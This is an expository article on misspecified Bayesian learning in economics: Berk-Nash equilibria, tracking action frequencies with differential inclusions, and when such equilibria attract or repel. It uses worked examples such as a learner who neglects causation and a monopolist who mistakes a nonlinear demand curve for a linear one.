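# Attracting and repelling equilibria of a learning process, and when action frequencies settle on a pure strategy

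## What is being learned, and what does it mean for play to settle?

In economics and game theory, a learning process is a model of someone who faces the same choice repeatedly, forms beliefs from the results and uses those beliefs to make the next choice. The results depend partly on the choices, so the learner's own actions affect the evidence they learn from. At an equilibrium of the process, the learner's behaviour produces results that support certain beliefs, and those beliefs lead the learner to keep behaving the same way. Some equilibria are attracting, so behaviour that starts nearby moves towards them. Others are repelling, so a small disturbance grows and carries behaviour away. A repelling equilibrium can therefore be a poor prediction of where behaviour will end up, even though it meets the definition of an equilibrium.

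Game theorists came to the subject through Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response to correct beliefs about the other players. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Learning and Equilibrium*, point out that rational players may not reach one, even when they all know that everyone is rational, because nothing coordinates their expectations, though experience of repeated play might. In statistics, Robert Berk worked out in 1966 what a Bayesian comes to believe when every hypothesis under consideration is false and the observer cannot influence the data. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, combined these lines of work to study learners whose hypotheses are false and whose actions shape the data.

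### The repeated decision

Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, study the problem with a single learner. In each period t = 1, 2, 3, … the learner picks an action x from a finite set. An outcome y then occurs with true probability Q(y | x), and the learner receives a payoff π(x, y). Q does not change over time. The learner knows its payoffs and observes its actions and their outcomes, but does not know Q.

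What it has is a set of models. A model θ gives a probability Q_θ(y | x) to each outcome after each action, and the learner's prior spreads weight over the whole set without leaving any region empty. After every period Bayes' rule updates the weights:

new weight on θ = old weight on θ × Q_θ(y | x) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all models)

A model gains weight when it gave the observed outcome a higher probability than the other models did on average. With a continuum of models, this average is an integral instead of a sum.

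A policy assigns an action to each belief. At some beliefs the learner is indifferent between actions, so the policy correspondence F gives the set of actions the learner may choose at each belief. The learner never randomises, so chance enters only through the outcomes. If long-run behaviour looks like a mixture of actions, it is because the learner keeps switching between them as its beliefs change.

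### Wrong models and the closest one

A learner is misspecified when its set of models does not contain the true Q. Esponda and Pouzo's examples include a consumer who takes a nonlinear price schedule for a linear one, and an instructor who does not know about regression to the mean. The instructor praises or criticises a student's performance and believes that the next performance equals the last one plus some effect of the feedback, but the two performances are independent. If the instructor mostly praises above-average work and criticises below-average work, the next performance tends to be worse after praise and better after criticism. The instructor concludes that criticism helps and praise harms, and more data of the same kind strengthen this conclusion.

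*Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) distinguishes misspecified inference from other errors and biases by this reliance on data. A misspecified learner's belief responds to evidence, and therefore to the learner's own behaviour, whereas a dogmatic false belief does not change. A correct specification does not guarantee correct beliefs either. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (2026) shows that a learner whose models include the truth can stay near a false belief permanently if its initial belief is close enough to the false one.

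Even if all the models are false, some still fit the data better than others. For example, a coin shows 1 half the time, and a learner compares two models, θ = 0.6 and θ = 0.3, where θ is the probability of a 1. Each 1 multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 0.6/0.3 = 2, and each 0 multiplies them by 0.4/0.7 = 4/7. A 1 and a 0 together multiply the odds by 8/7, so after a hundred flips with fifty 1s, even odds become (8/7)^50, or about 794 to 1.

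The Kullback–Leibler divergence condenses this arithmetic into one number per model. It is the average log-likelihood ratio by which the truth outperforms the model on data from the truth:

K(θ) = Σ_y q(y) ln [ q(y) / q_θ(y) ]

Here q(y) is the true probability of outcome y, and q_θ(y) is the model's. The divergence is zero if the two agree on every outcome and positive otherwise. For the fair coin, the model 0.6 has divergence ½ ln(0.5/0.6) + ½ ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.020, and the model 0.3 has divergence 0.087. The gap of 0.067 per flip adds up to about 6.7 over a hundred flips, and e^6.7 gives the odds of roughly 800 to 1. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, consider the same coin with the models 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The learner's belief concentrates on 0.6 with probability one.

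Closeness here is measured by divergence, which can rank models differently from the numerical gap between probabilities. If the true probability is 0.9, the model 0.99 is numerically nearer than the model 0.8, but its divergence is about four times as large (0.144 against 0.037), because a model incurs a large penalty each time an outcome to which it gives almost no probability occurs.

When the outcome depends on the action, each action x has its own divergence K(θ, x). If σ(x) is the share of periods in which the learner took x, the overall misfit is K(θ, σ) = Σ_x σ(x) K(θ, x), and the closest model θ(σ) minimises this sum. A model can be badly wrong about an action and still have a low overall misfit if the learner hardly ever takes that action. A different model may therefore fit best when the mix of actions changes.

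### Actions, frequencies and beliefs

"Play settles" can mean several things. In the strict sense used in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2021), the action settles if, from some period on, the learner always takes the same action. The action frequency σ_t, the share of the first t periods in which the learner took each action, converges if those shares approach fixed numbers. The belief converges if the weights on the models approach a fixed distribution, for example one that puts all its weight on a single θ.

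If the action settles, the frequency converges too. The converse fails. Suppose the learner plays x1, x2, x1, x2 and so on without end. The frequency of x1 after each period runs

1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, 4/7, …

and tends to 1/2, although the learner switches action every single period. A frequency may even converge to 1 without the action settling. Let the learner take x2 in periods 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and x1 otherwise. By period 10,000 it has taken x2 a hundred times, which is 1 per cent, and the share keeps falling towards zero, but there is always another x2 to come.

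Frequencies can also fail to converge. If a learner plays x1 once, x2 twice, x1 four times, x2 eight times, and so on, doubling the length of each run, the frequency of x1 oscillates forever between about 2/3 and 1/3.

A learner's beliefs can keep changing even when its actions have settled. In Berk's example, the coin is fair, but the learner considers only two models, in which the probability of a 1 is 1/4 or 3/4. Both are wrong by the same amount. Every 0 multiplies the odds in favour of 1/4 by three and every 1 divides them by three, so the logarithm of the odds is a random walk with no drift, which eventually exceeds any bound in both directions. The learner therefore keeps alternating between near certainty of 1/4 and near certainty of 3/4, even if it has only one action available. Fudenberg and colleagues note that actions can also vary for ever under a fixed belief if that belief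 leaves the learner indifferent between them.

Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto build their theory on the action frequency because it can converge where the action does not, and because it determines both a single learner's long-run average payoff and which models fit the accumulated data best. In games, though, each player's frequencies can converge to an equilibrium while the players' joint behaviour looks nothing like it. Fudenberg and Levine retell an example from fictitious play, a rule under which each player responds optimally to the past frequencies of the opponent's actions. Two players each choose A or B, and each earns 1 if their choices differ and nothing if they match. Suppose both start out thinking the other is slightly more likely to choose B. Both then choose A, then both choose B, and they keep alternating together. Each player's frequencies tend to one half, which is the game's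 mixed Nash equilibrium. Independent coin tosses would earn each player 1/2 per period on average, but these players always match and so earn nothing.

### A two-action example

A small example introduced by Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto shows both attraction and repulsion. The learner chooses between two actions, x1 and x2, and the outcome is 0 or 1. The probability of outcome 1 is 3/4 after x1 and 1/4 after x2. The learner believes that its action doesn't affect the outcome, so each of its models is a single number θ between 0 and 1, the probability of outcome 1 under either action. No θ equals both 3/4 and 1/4, so the learner is misspecified. Fudenberg and colleagues call this error causation neglect.

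The closest model follows from a short calculation. If the learner takes x1 with frequency σ(x1), the overall share of 1s in its data tends to be

p = (3/4) σ(x1) + (1/4) (1 − σ(x1)) = 1/4 + σ(x1)/2.

Leaving out terms that do not involve θ, the divergence is −p ln θ − (1 − p) ln(1 − θ). Its derivative, −p/θ + (1 − p)/(1 − θ), is zero only at θ = p, and the function curves upward, so this is the minimum. Hence

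θ(σ) = 1/4 + σ(x1)/2.

The learner comes to believe in the average that its own actions produce. Constant play of x1 leads it to 3/4, constant play of x2 to 1/4, and an even split to 1/2. After constant play of x1, the model 3/4 fits the data perfectly, and the learner sees no evidence that this model is wrong about x2. At an even split, the best model misses by about 0.13 per period, but the learner can't find a better one because it considers no other kind of model.

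Payoffs decide what the learner does with this belief.

| | x1 pays 1 when | x2 pays 1 when | The learner prefers x1 when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs A | the outcome is 0 | the outcome is 1 | θ is below 1/2 |
| Payoffs B | the outcome is 1 | the outcome is 0 | θ is above 1/2 |

Payoffs A are those of the original example, and payoffs B swap the roles of the two outcomes. If the learner's belief is spread over several models, the average θ under that belief replaces θ in the last column. The learner is indifferent when θ or its average is exactly 1/2.

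Suppose the learner starts with a uniform prior over θ, whose average is 1/2, breaks the tie by choosing x1, and observes a 1. Its average θ rises to 2/3. It now prefers x2 under payoffs A but x1 under payoffs B, where a second 1 would raise the average to 3/4 and strengthen the preference. Playing x1 more often always raises θ(σ), which makes x1 less appealing under payoffs A and more appealing under payoffs B.

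This contrast is due to the beliefs, not the real payoffs. Each action pays off with probability 1/4 under payoffs A and 3/4 under payoffs B, so someone who knew the truth would be indifferent between the actions in both versions.

### Why the learner looks only one period ahead

Most of this theory assumes a myopic learner, which maximises its expected payoff in the current period. A patient learner might accept a lower payoff today in order to learn more. *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (2015) separates passive learning, where the learner has no reason to experiment, from active learning, where some actions reveal more than others. Patience makes no difference in the two-action example, because the learner thinks both actions are equally informative. It expects the same future whichever action it takes, so it can simply maximise its current expected payoff.

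In other problems, patience affects the path of play more than where it ends. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that if play settles on an action, that action is myopically optimal given the models that fit best, however patient the learner is. Intuitively, play cannot settle while the learner still sees a gain from experimenting. But that gain may never disappear. Esponda and Pouzo's 2026 chapter cites a result of Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack in which patient learners keep experimenting where myopic ones would have settled. Assuming myopia is therefore fairly safe for working out where a single learner could stop, but less safe for working out whether it stops.

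With several players, a player may also be tempted to teach the opponent. Fudenberg and Kreps (1992), in *Learning Mixed Equilibria*, describe a game in which player 1 always earns one unit more from row 2 than from row 1. A myopic player 1 chooses row 2, player 2 learns to answer with column 1, and player 1 earns 2 per period. If player 1 keeps choosing row 1 instead, player 2 learns to answer with column 2, and player 1 earns 3. A patient player 1 who understood how player 2 learns would therefore keep choosing row 1.

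Fudenberg and Kreps call the combination of myopia and repeated encounters between the same opponents "fairly unsavory". Heavy discounting of the future would justify it, but learning needs frequent play, and people who play frequently have little reason to discount so heavily. Their better defence is a large population. If each role has five thousand people, matched at random and unaware of how their current opponents have behaved before, punishing or rewarding an opponent is pointless because the two are unlikely to meet again soon. Fudenberg and Takahashi (2011) describe such agents as taking part in many plays of a stage game, the one-period game, rather than a single play of a repeated game. They therefore can't influence opponents through the threats and promises across periods that sustain cooperation in the theory of repeated games.

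Assuming that players are myopic also avoids an infinite regress. Esponda and Pouzo observe that once players try to influence one another's learning, a theorist must specify what each believes about the others' learning rules, what each believes about those beliefs, and so on without end. But the assumption makes the theory better suited to large, anonymous populations than to two firms that have watched each other for years.

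## How do past frequencies govern future play, and where can they come to rest?

A myopic learner's next action depends only on its current belief, but that belief depends on every past action and outcome. Esponda and colleagues show that, after enough periods, the action frequency determines the belief up to a small error. This simplifies the problem, because the analysis can track the frequency alone. The past frequency determines which actions the learner may take next, and those actions change the frequency.

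### From frequencies to beliefs

After t periods, the weight on a model θ is proportional to its prior weight times e^(−t L_t(θ)), where

L_t(θ) = (1/t) × Σ_{s=1,…,t} ln [ Q(y_s | x_s) / Q_θ(y_s | x_s) ]

is the average log-likelihood ratio by which the truth has outperformed the model so far. This is Bayes' rule in another form. The true probabilities contribute the same factor to every model's weight, so including them changes nothing.

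If the learner drew its actions independently from a fixed distribution σ, L_t(θ) would converge to the divergence K(θ, σ) by the law of large numbers. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that with independent data the belief concentrates on the closest models, a set Berk called the asymptotic carrier. The belief need not converge to any fixed distribution over that set, as in the example of the coin with two equally wrong models. Esponda and Pouzo add in their 2026 chapter that the weight on any closed set of models that excludes the closest ones falls roughly like e^(−ρt), where ρ is the gap in divergence between the best model in that set and the best model overall.

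A surprising outcome today changes the learner's belief and may therefore change tomorrow's action, so the actions are not independent draws. But once the learner has chosen an action x, the outcome comes from the same distribution Q(· | x) whatever happened before. In each period, the realised log-likelihood ratio therefore differs from its expected value, given the action, by an error whose mean is zero given the past. These errors form a martingale difference sequence, and their running average tends to zero as long as their variances stay bounded. The average of the expected values is exactly K(θ, σ_t), since each action x accounts for a share σ_t(x) of the periods. The difference between L_t(θ) and K(θ, σ_t) therefore tends to zero even if σ_t never converges.

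They must do so for all models at once, because the learner compares all of them. Esponda and colleagues cover the set of models with finitely many small neighbourhoods, within which the log-likelihood ratios barely vary on average, and apply the argument to each neighbourhood. They assume that the set of models is closed and bounded, that predictions vary continuously with θ, and that the log-likelihood ratios are not too large. In particular, no possible observation may rule out a model. The two-action example violates this last condition at the endpoints of its interval, where, for example, the model θ = 0 assigns probability zero to observing a 1. Restricting the interval to [0.01, 0.99] restores the condition without changing any of the closest models.

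The exponential weights complete the proof. Let K*(σ_t) be the smallest divergence that any model achieves at the current frequency, and call K(θ, σ_t) − K*(σ_t) the model's excess misfit. Choose a small ε and compare the models whose excess misfit is at least ε with those whose excess misfit is at most ε/2. Once L_t is within ε/8 of the divergence for every model, the weight of the poor models relative to the good ones is at most

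e^(−t(ε − ε/8)) ÷ [ κ e^(−t(ε/2 + ε/8)) ] = e^(−tε/4) / κ,

where κ is a lower bound on the prior weight of the good models. The good models change as the frequency changes, so κ has to serve for every frequency. It can, because the divergence is continuous and the prior leaves no region of models empty. The bound goes to zero for every ε, which gives the theorem: with probability one,

∫ [ K(θ, σ_t) − K*(σ_t) ] μ_{t+1}(dθ) → 0,

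where μ_{t+1} is the belief after t periods. The average excess misfit under the learner's belief vanishes, whether or not play converges and whether or not the learner's policy is optimal.

The theorem concerns models that are nearly closest because the belief may never concentrate on the closest one. Suppose the learner has two models and the first always fits better, but its advantage shrinks like 1/t. Multiplying the advantage by t periods of data gives 1, so apart from sampling noise the odds in favour of the first model stay near e, or about 2.7 to 1. If the frequency converges to some σ, the belief does concentrate on the closest models at σ. Esponda and Pouzo had earlier extended Berk's conclusion to the case where the distribution of actions converges. Their result could be used to describe a steady state, but not to determine whether play would reach one.

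In the two-action example with a uniform prior, the mean of the learner's belief about θ after t periods is (number of 1s + 1)/(t + 2), and the standard deviation is at most about 1/(2√t), or 0.005 after 10,000 periods. The share of 1s stays close to θ(σ_t) = 1/4 + σ_t(x1)/2. If this learner ignored its payoffs and followed the doubling runs from the previous section, in which the frequency of x1 oscillates between about 2/3 and 1/3, its belief would keep narrowing while its centre moved back and forth between 7/12 and 5/12 for ever.

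### The slow clock

Let 1(x) stand for the frequency that gives action x all the weight. One more period of play changes the action frequency to

σ_{t+1} = σ_t + (1/(t+1)) × (1(x_{t+1}) − σ_t).

After t periods, the next action moves the frequency 1/(t+1) of the way towards that action. If a learner has taken x1 in six of nine periods, one more x1 raises x1's share from 2/3 to 7/10. If the share is 2/3 after 9,999 periods, one more x1 raises it by only 1/30,000.

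A learner with a long history therefore needs many more periods to change its frequency than a learner with a short one. Suppose that after t periods it plays only x1. By period 2t the combined share of the other actions has halved, and this is true whether t is ten or ten thousand. It is the ratio between the two dates that matters. A clock that runs at a steady pace for the frequency must therefore slow down relative to the calendar, advancing by only 1/t in period t. After t periods it shows

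τ_t = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/t,

which is close to ln t + 0.58. One unit on this clock lasts from period 100 to about period 272, or from period 10,000 to about period 27,183. The first million periods take up only 14.4 units.

Dividing the change in σ by the time elapsed on this clock cancels the factor 1/(t+1). The frequency's speed is therefore 1(x_{t+1}) − σ_t, the gap between the latest action and the current frequency. Esponda and colleagues place the points σ_1, σ_2, σ_3, … at their times on the slow clock, join them with straight lines, and study the resulting continuous path w(τ).

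### Why the motion needs a differential inclusion

The speed still depends on the next action, which depends on the belief. But after many periods the belief is close to one that puts all its weight on models that fit the current frequency best. The set of those models, Θ(σ), usually has a single member, though several models may tie. Write ΔΘ(σ) for all the beliefs over this set, and F(ΔΘ(σ)) for the actions that at least one of those beliefs allows. Adding every mixture of those actions gives ΔF(ΔΘ(σ)). Once the approximation errors have vanished, the frequency obeys

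σ̇ ∈ ΔF(ΔΘ(σ)) − σ,

where σ̇ is its rate of change on the slow clock. At every moment it heads towards some mixture of the actions that the learner might currently choose. Mixtures appear although the learner never randomises, because even a brief stretch of slow time contains many periods. After a million periods, a hundredth of a unit covers about ten thousand more, and the learner can switch between allowed actions many times in that span.

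In the two-action example, let σ be the share of x1. The rule becomes:

| | σ̇ when σ is below 1/2 | σ̇ when σ = 1/2 | σ̇ when σ is above 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs A | 1 − σ, so the share rises | anything from −1/2 to 1/2 | −σ, so the share falls |
| Payoffs B | −σ, so the share falls | anything from −1/2 to 1/2 | 1 − σ, so the share rises |

The middle column makes this a differential inclusion instead of an ordinary differential equation. At σ = 1/2 the closest model is θ = 1/2, where the learner is indifferent. The average of its actual belief will be slightly above or below 1/2, depending on recent luck, and this small difference decides the action. We can't tell from the frequency alone which side of 1/2 the average is on.

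Assuming that the learner always breaks ties in favour of x1 does not avoid the problem, because under payoffs A the resulting equation has no solution that starts at 1/2. The frequency cannot stay at 1/2, because the equation prescribes a speed of 1/2 there. It cannot rise, because the speed is negative everywhere above 1/2, and it cannot fall, because the speed is positive below 1/2. The inclusion restores a solution by allowing a speed of zero at the tie. Under payoffs B it allows several solutions from 1/2, since the frequency may stay there for ever or wait for any length of time and then leave in either direction.

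In general, a solution exists from every starting frequency as long as the policy correspondence F is upper hemicontinuous. This means that if the learner may take an action at beliefs arbitrarily close to μ, it may also take that action at μ. Optimal choice has this property, and so do many rules of thumb. Smoothing the learner's choices near a tie would instead give an ordinary differential equation. Esponda and colleagues considered this in a May 2019 draft but decided against it because the equation would only approximate the learner's behaviour.

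How closely does the real frequency follow these solutions? The methods come from Michel Benaïm, Josef Hofbauer and Sylvain Sorin, who in 2005 extended the theory of stochastic approximation, which compares random step-by-step processes with smooth motion, to differential inclusions. In the form that Esponda and Pouzo gave the result in January 2026, with probability one and for every fixed horizon T,

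lim_{τ→∞} inf_{σ(·)} sup_{0≤s≤T} ‖ w(τ+s) − σ(s) ‖ = 0.

The infimum runs over all solutions of the inclusion from all starting points. For any horizon T and any tolerance, from some time on there is always a solution that starts and stays within that tolerance of the frequency as the frequency evolves over the next T units of slow time. The October 2019 preprint had the solution start exactly at the current frequency, a difference that matters for repelling equilibria.

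A horizon of three units takes the learner from period 1,000 to about period 20,000, which is long but still finite. Successive stretches of play may match different solutions, with a small jump at each join, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the frequency follows any one solution forever. Ruling out a slow drift away requires some form of attraction.

### If the frequency converges, its limit is an equilibrium

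The inclusion allows a frequency σ to stay where it is if zero is among the permitted speeds, that is, if

σ ∈ ΔF(ΔΘ(σ)).

Esponda and colleagues define an equilibrium this way. Equivalently, for every action x with a positive share, there is a belief μ_x over the closest models at σ under which the learner may choose x. At least one equilibrium always exists by Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which economists also use to show that finite games have Nash equilibria.

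If the frequency converges to some σ*, then σ* must be an equilibrium. Suppose it is not. Then some action x has a positive share at σ*, although no belief over the closest models allows x. Because F is upper hemicontinuous, beliefs sufficiently close to these don't allow x either. Since the frequency converges, the learner's belief eventually comes that close and stays there, so the learner never takes x from some period t₀ on. The share of x by period t is then at most t₀/t, which tends to zero. This contradicts the positive share of x at σ*.

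Esponda and colleagues' proof of this result also shows that play cannot stay near a frequency that is not an equilibrium, even without converging to it. While the frequency is close to such a point, no belief allows x, and the share of x falls like e^(−s) along every solution of the inclusion, where s is slow time. If close means a share between 0.2 and 0.4, every solution must leave that range within ln 2 ≈ 0.7 units of slow time, during which the number of periods doubles. The actual frequency tracks a solution over that horizon, so it must also move away.

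In the two-action example, the only equilibrium under payoffs A is σ = 1/2, because constant play of either action leads the learner to prefer the other. Under payoffs B, constant play of either action leads the learner to prefer that same action, so both pure frequencies are equilibria, as is σ = 1/2. The theorem therefore leaves one candidate limit under payoffs A and three under payoffs B. It does not establish that the frequency converges in either case, or which of the three limits it would reach under payoffs B.

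### One belief for all actions, or one for each

Esponda and Pouzo originally defined equilibrium more narrowly. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, a single belief over the closest models makes every action in use optimal for the current period. The definition above lets a different belief justify each action. In their 2026 chapter, Esponda and Pouzo call this wider notion a generalised Berk–Nash equilibrium when the learner is myopic. The two notions coincide for pure equilibria, where there is only one action to justify.

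Fudenberg and Levine introduced a similar distinction in 1993 for games in which a whole population fills each player's role, so that different people may have had different experiences. A single learner can also hold different beliefs at different times. To find a belief that justifies x, one looks only at the periods in which the learner took x and picks a subsequence of them along which its beliefs converge. The limit may be different for another action, because one looks at other periods.

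Esponda and colleagues construct an example where this happens. The learner tries to match its action to the state, which is either A or B. Action xA yields 1 in state A and 0 in state B, and action xB does the reverse. A safe action yields 0.55 in either state but does not reveal the state. The learner believes that its actions do not affect the state and considers only two models, in which the probability of B is 1/4 or 3/4. In fact, xA always produces state B and xB always produces state A, so every attempt to match fails.

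Let R be the learner's odds on the model 3/4 against the model 1/4. Each observation of B multiplies R by three, and each observation of A divides it by three. A myopic learner takes xA if R is below 2/3, takes xB if R is above 3/2, and otherwise plays safe. If R starts at 0.3, the learner takes xA and observes B, which raises R to 0.9. It then plays safe forever and learns nothing more. If R starts at 0.6, the learner takes xA and observes B, which raises R to 1.8. It then takes xB and observes A, which returns R to 0.6, and the cycle repeats forever. In each period of the cycle, the learner expects a payoff of about 0.56 or 0.57 but gets zero.

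The frequency in this cycle converges to an even split between xA and xB, so the even split must be an equilibrium. When the two actions have equal shares, both models fit equally well, so any belief over them is possible. A belief with odds of 0.6 justifies xA, and one with odds of 1.8 justifies xB. No single belief justifies both, because the learner prefers the safe action whenever it is close to undecided between the two states. The even split is therefore a generalised Berk–Nash equilibrium but not a Berk–Nash equilibrium.

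Esponda and colleagues concede that this learner is "a bit too silly", and say they made outcomes deterministic to keep the dynamics easy to follow. The cycle also depends on beliefs moving in large steps. The range of odds in which the learner plays safe spans a factor of 9/4, and each observation changes the odds by a factor of three, so from some starting points the learner jumps over the safe range every time. Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack study a related problem in continuous time, where beliefs can also move by tiny amounts. Their learner always ends up in the safe range if it is impatient enough to play safe at some beliefs. The differential inclusion cannot distinguish these cases because it does not include the prior or the size of belief changes. In the two-model problem, it shows only that xA and xB end up with equal shares of the periods in which the learner does not play safe.

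### Weak identification

In the matching example, the two closest models predict different outcome probabilities for the actions in use. Weak identification rules out such differences. It holds at σ if all the closest models at σ predict the same outcome probabilities for every action with a positive share, though their predictions may differ for actions the learner doesn't take. Any belief over the closest models then gives the same expected payoffs to the actions in use, so a myopic learner needs only one belief to justify all of them. Every generalised Berk–Nash equilibrium at which weak identification holds is therefore a Berk–Nash equilibrium.

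One way to restore weak identification in the matching example is to let the learner consider every probability of B between 1/4 and 3/4, instead of just the two extremes. If it splits its attempts evenly between xA and xB, the single closest model is now 1/2, and a learner who believes 1/2 plays safe. The even split is therefore no longer an equilibrium, and the only one left is always playing safe. None of the added models is correct, but adding them is enough to remove the cycle as a possible resting place.

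Weak identification always holds for a correctly specified learner, because its smallest divergence is zero and a model can reach zero only by correctly predicting the outcome of every action in use. The learner may still be wrong about other actions. In *Persistent Misperception*, for example, a learner estimates a line, y = α + βx plus noise, and also chooses x. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* calls a belief an equilibrium belief if the action it prescribes produces no surprise on average. Suppose the truth is y = 1 + 2x and the learner earns y − x²/2, so it sets x equal to its estimate of the slope. If it believes that y = 2 + x, it chooses x = 1 and expects an outcome of 3, which matches the actual average. It earns 2.5 per period, although x = 2 would earn 3. Every line through the point (1, 3) fits the data from x = 1 equally well, so these data cannot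 correct the mistake.

This learner is also in a self-confirming equilibrium, a game theory concept in which a player's beliefs agree with everything the player observes but may be wrong about what would happen otherwise. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) contrasts this concept with Berk–Nash equilibrium. Self-confirming beliefs must fit the observations at every action in use, whereas Berk–Nash equilibrium only requires the weighted divergence to be as small as the learner's models allow, even if it is well above zero. Under payoffs B, the two pure equilibria meet both requirements because the closest model at each is exactly right about the action in use. The even split meets only the Berk–Nash requirement because its closest model is wrong about both actions.

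### Patient learners

Berk–Nash equilibrium also requires actions to be best for the current period, which a patient learner's actions need not be. But Esponda and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of a patient learner that satisfies weak identification is also a Berk–Nash equilibrium. The closest models all predict the same outcomes for the actions in use, so a learner who believes in those models expects to learn nothing from these actions. An action it doesn't use might be informative, and information never has a negative value for a Bayesian who maximises expected payoffs. So if the learner still prefers the actions in use after counting the value of that information, their expected payoff in the current period must be at least as high as any other action's.

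The converse fails because a patient learner may abandon a Berk–Nash equilibrium to experiment, so a patient learner can have fewer equilibria than a myopic one. In the matching problem with a full interval of models, however, playing safe remains an equilibrium however patient the learner is. One of the beliefs that justify playing safe puts all its weight on the model 1/2, and a learner who is certain of a model sees nothing to gain from testing it.

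With only the two extreme models, patience has the opposite effect. A sufficiently patient learner never plays safe, because it expects to find out soon which model is correct and to earn 3/4 per period from then on. It keeps switching between xA and xB, and the frequency of each tends to one half. This even split is an equilibrium for the patient learner but not a Berk–Nash equilibrium, because no belief makes both actions optimal for the current period. Weak identification therefore justifies equating long-run play with myopic equilibrium, which can otherwise be wrong.

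### Mixed equilibria without randomisation

In most of game theory, a mixed strategy is a set of probabilities with which a player randomises. The learner here never randomises, and Esponda and Pouzo distinguish two ways to interpret a mixed equilibrium in such a model.

The first, which goes back to John Harsanyi, adds a small random shock to each action's payoff in each period. The learner observes the shocks and chooses the best action given its belief and the shocks. To an outsider who sees only the belief, the choice looks random, with probabilities that change smoothly with the belief. If these probabilities converge, their limit is a version of Berk–Nash equilibrium that includes the shocks, and this version approaches an ordinary Berk–Nash equilibrium as the shocks become small. A single belief is enough to justify all the actions, because every action has some chance of being chosen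 in every period.

The second reading needs no shocks because the mixture is the learner's action frequency. The learner can hold different beliefs when taking different actions, so this reading leads to the generalised form of equilibrium unless weak identification holds.

Esponda and Pouzo illustrate the second reading with a monopolist, an example that goes back to Yaw Nyarko's 1991 work. The firm charges either 2 or 10, and its average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high price. It believes average sales follow a line, α − β × price, with α between 33 and 40 and β between 3 and 3.5. The line that fits both prices has α = 42 and β = 4, values the firm does not consider possible.

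If the firm always charged 2, its closest model would be α = 40 and β = 3. Under that model, a price of 10 would bring in 100 per period, compared with 68 at the low price, so the firm would want to switch. If it always charged 10, every closest model would favour the low price. There is therefore no pure equilibrium, and the price never settles. In the only equilibrium, the firm charges 10 in one period out of 36. Its closest model is then α = 40 and β = 10/3, and under that model both prices would bring in 66.67 per period.

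The low price actually brings in 68 and the high price 20, so the firm would do best never to charge 10. Yet its average revenue at the equilibrium frequency, (35 × 68 + 20)/36, is also 66.67, as it expects. The two match because, with α held at its upper limit, the best-fitting β makes the errors in predicted sales, weighted by price, cancel out over time, and revenue is price times sales. The firm therefore can't detect its mistake from its overall revenue, even though its prediction for each price is wrong.

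## What makes an equilibrium attracting?

The monopolist in the previous section has a single equilibrium, in which it charges the high price in one period out of 36. So if the frequency of the high price converges, its limit must be 1/36, but it might not converge. To find out whether it does, we need to know how the frequency changes when it is not 1/36.

### Attracting sets and their basins

Esponda and colleagues call a set A of frequencies attracting if it has a neighbourhood U with the following property. For every distance ε > 0 there is a time T such that

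d(σ(s), A) < ε for all s > T,

for every solution σ(·) of the differential inclusion that starts anywhere in U. Here d(σ(s), A) is the distance from the solution to the nearest point of A, and s is slow time. An equilibrium is attracting if the set that contains only that equilibrium is attracting. The basin of A is the largest neighbourhood U that works, and A is globally attracting if its basin contains every frequency.

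Under payoffs B in the two-action example, both pure equilibria are attracting. If the share of x1 starts above 1/2, its distance from 1 shrinks like e^(−s), so the basin of constant play of x1 consists of all shares above 1/2. The basin of constant play of x2 consists of all shares below 1/2. The even split is also an equilibrium, but it is not attracting because solutions that start slightly to either side of it move away.

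This definition also admits sets that are larger than necessary. For example, the set of all frequencies is always globally attracting, which is uninformative. Benaïm, Hofbauer and Sorin (2005), in *Stochastic Approximations and Differential Inclusions*, reserve the word attractor for a compact attracting set that is also invariant, meaning that each of its points lies on a solution that stays in the set for all time, past and future. Every compact attracting set contains an attractor, so one can always discard the unnecessary points.

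### Why one time limit must serve for all starting points

For A to be attracting, solutions that start near A must converge to it uniformly, not just each at its own pace. The action frequency may track a different solution on each finite stretch of slow time, and the next solution may take much longer to converge than the last one.

A point moving round a circle, an example unrelated to learning, shows what can go wrong even when every solution converges to a resting point. The point's speed is 1 − cos φ, where φ is the angle it has travelled past the resting point. The speed is zero at the resting point and positive everywhere else, so every solution converges to the resting point. But a point that starts at a small angle φ past it must go all the way round, and takes about 2/φ units of time just to reach the opposite side. That is 200 units if φ = 0.01 and 2,000 if φ = 0.001, so no single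 time limit works for all starting points. A process that follows these solutions with small errors can slip past the resting point on every lap and circle forever, even if the errors shrink to zero.

Requiring a single time limit rules this out. Benaïm and colleagues show that a compact set is an attractor exactly when it is asymptotically stable, meaning that it is invariant, solutions that start close enough to it stay close, and all solutions from some neighbourhood converge to it. The resting point on the circle fails to be an attractor only because some solutions that start close to it move far away before they return.

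With a single time limit, one can prove that the action frequency approaches any globally attracting set A with probability one. The proof by Esponda and colleagues joins finite stretches into a chain:

1. Fix a distance ε. Choose T so that every solution, wherever it starts, is within ε/2 of A at all times from T to 2T.
2. Wait until the tracking error is small. After some date τ*, the path w of the action frequency stays within ε/2 of some solution over every stretch of length 2T.
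3. Start from any date τ after τ*. Between τ + T and τ + 2T, the path is within ε/2 of a solution that is itself within ε/2 of A, so the path is within ε of A.
4. Repeat the argument from τ + T, which covers the time from τ + 2T to τ + 3T, then from τ + 2T, and so on. The path therefore stays within ε of A for ever after τ + T.

Since this argument works for every ε, the distance from the frequency to A tends to zero. T depends only on ε, so we can fix it first and then wait until tracking is accurate over stretches of length 2T. If T also depended on the starting point, each new step of the argument might need a longer stretch, over which tracking might not yet be accurate.

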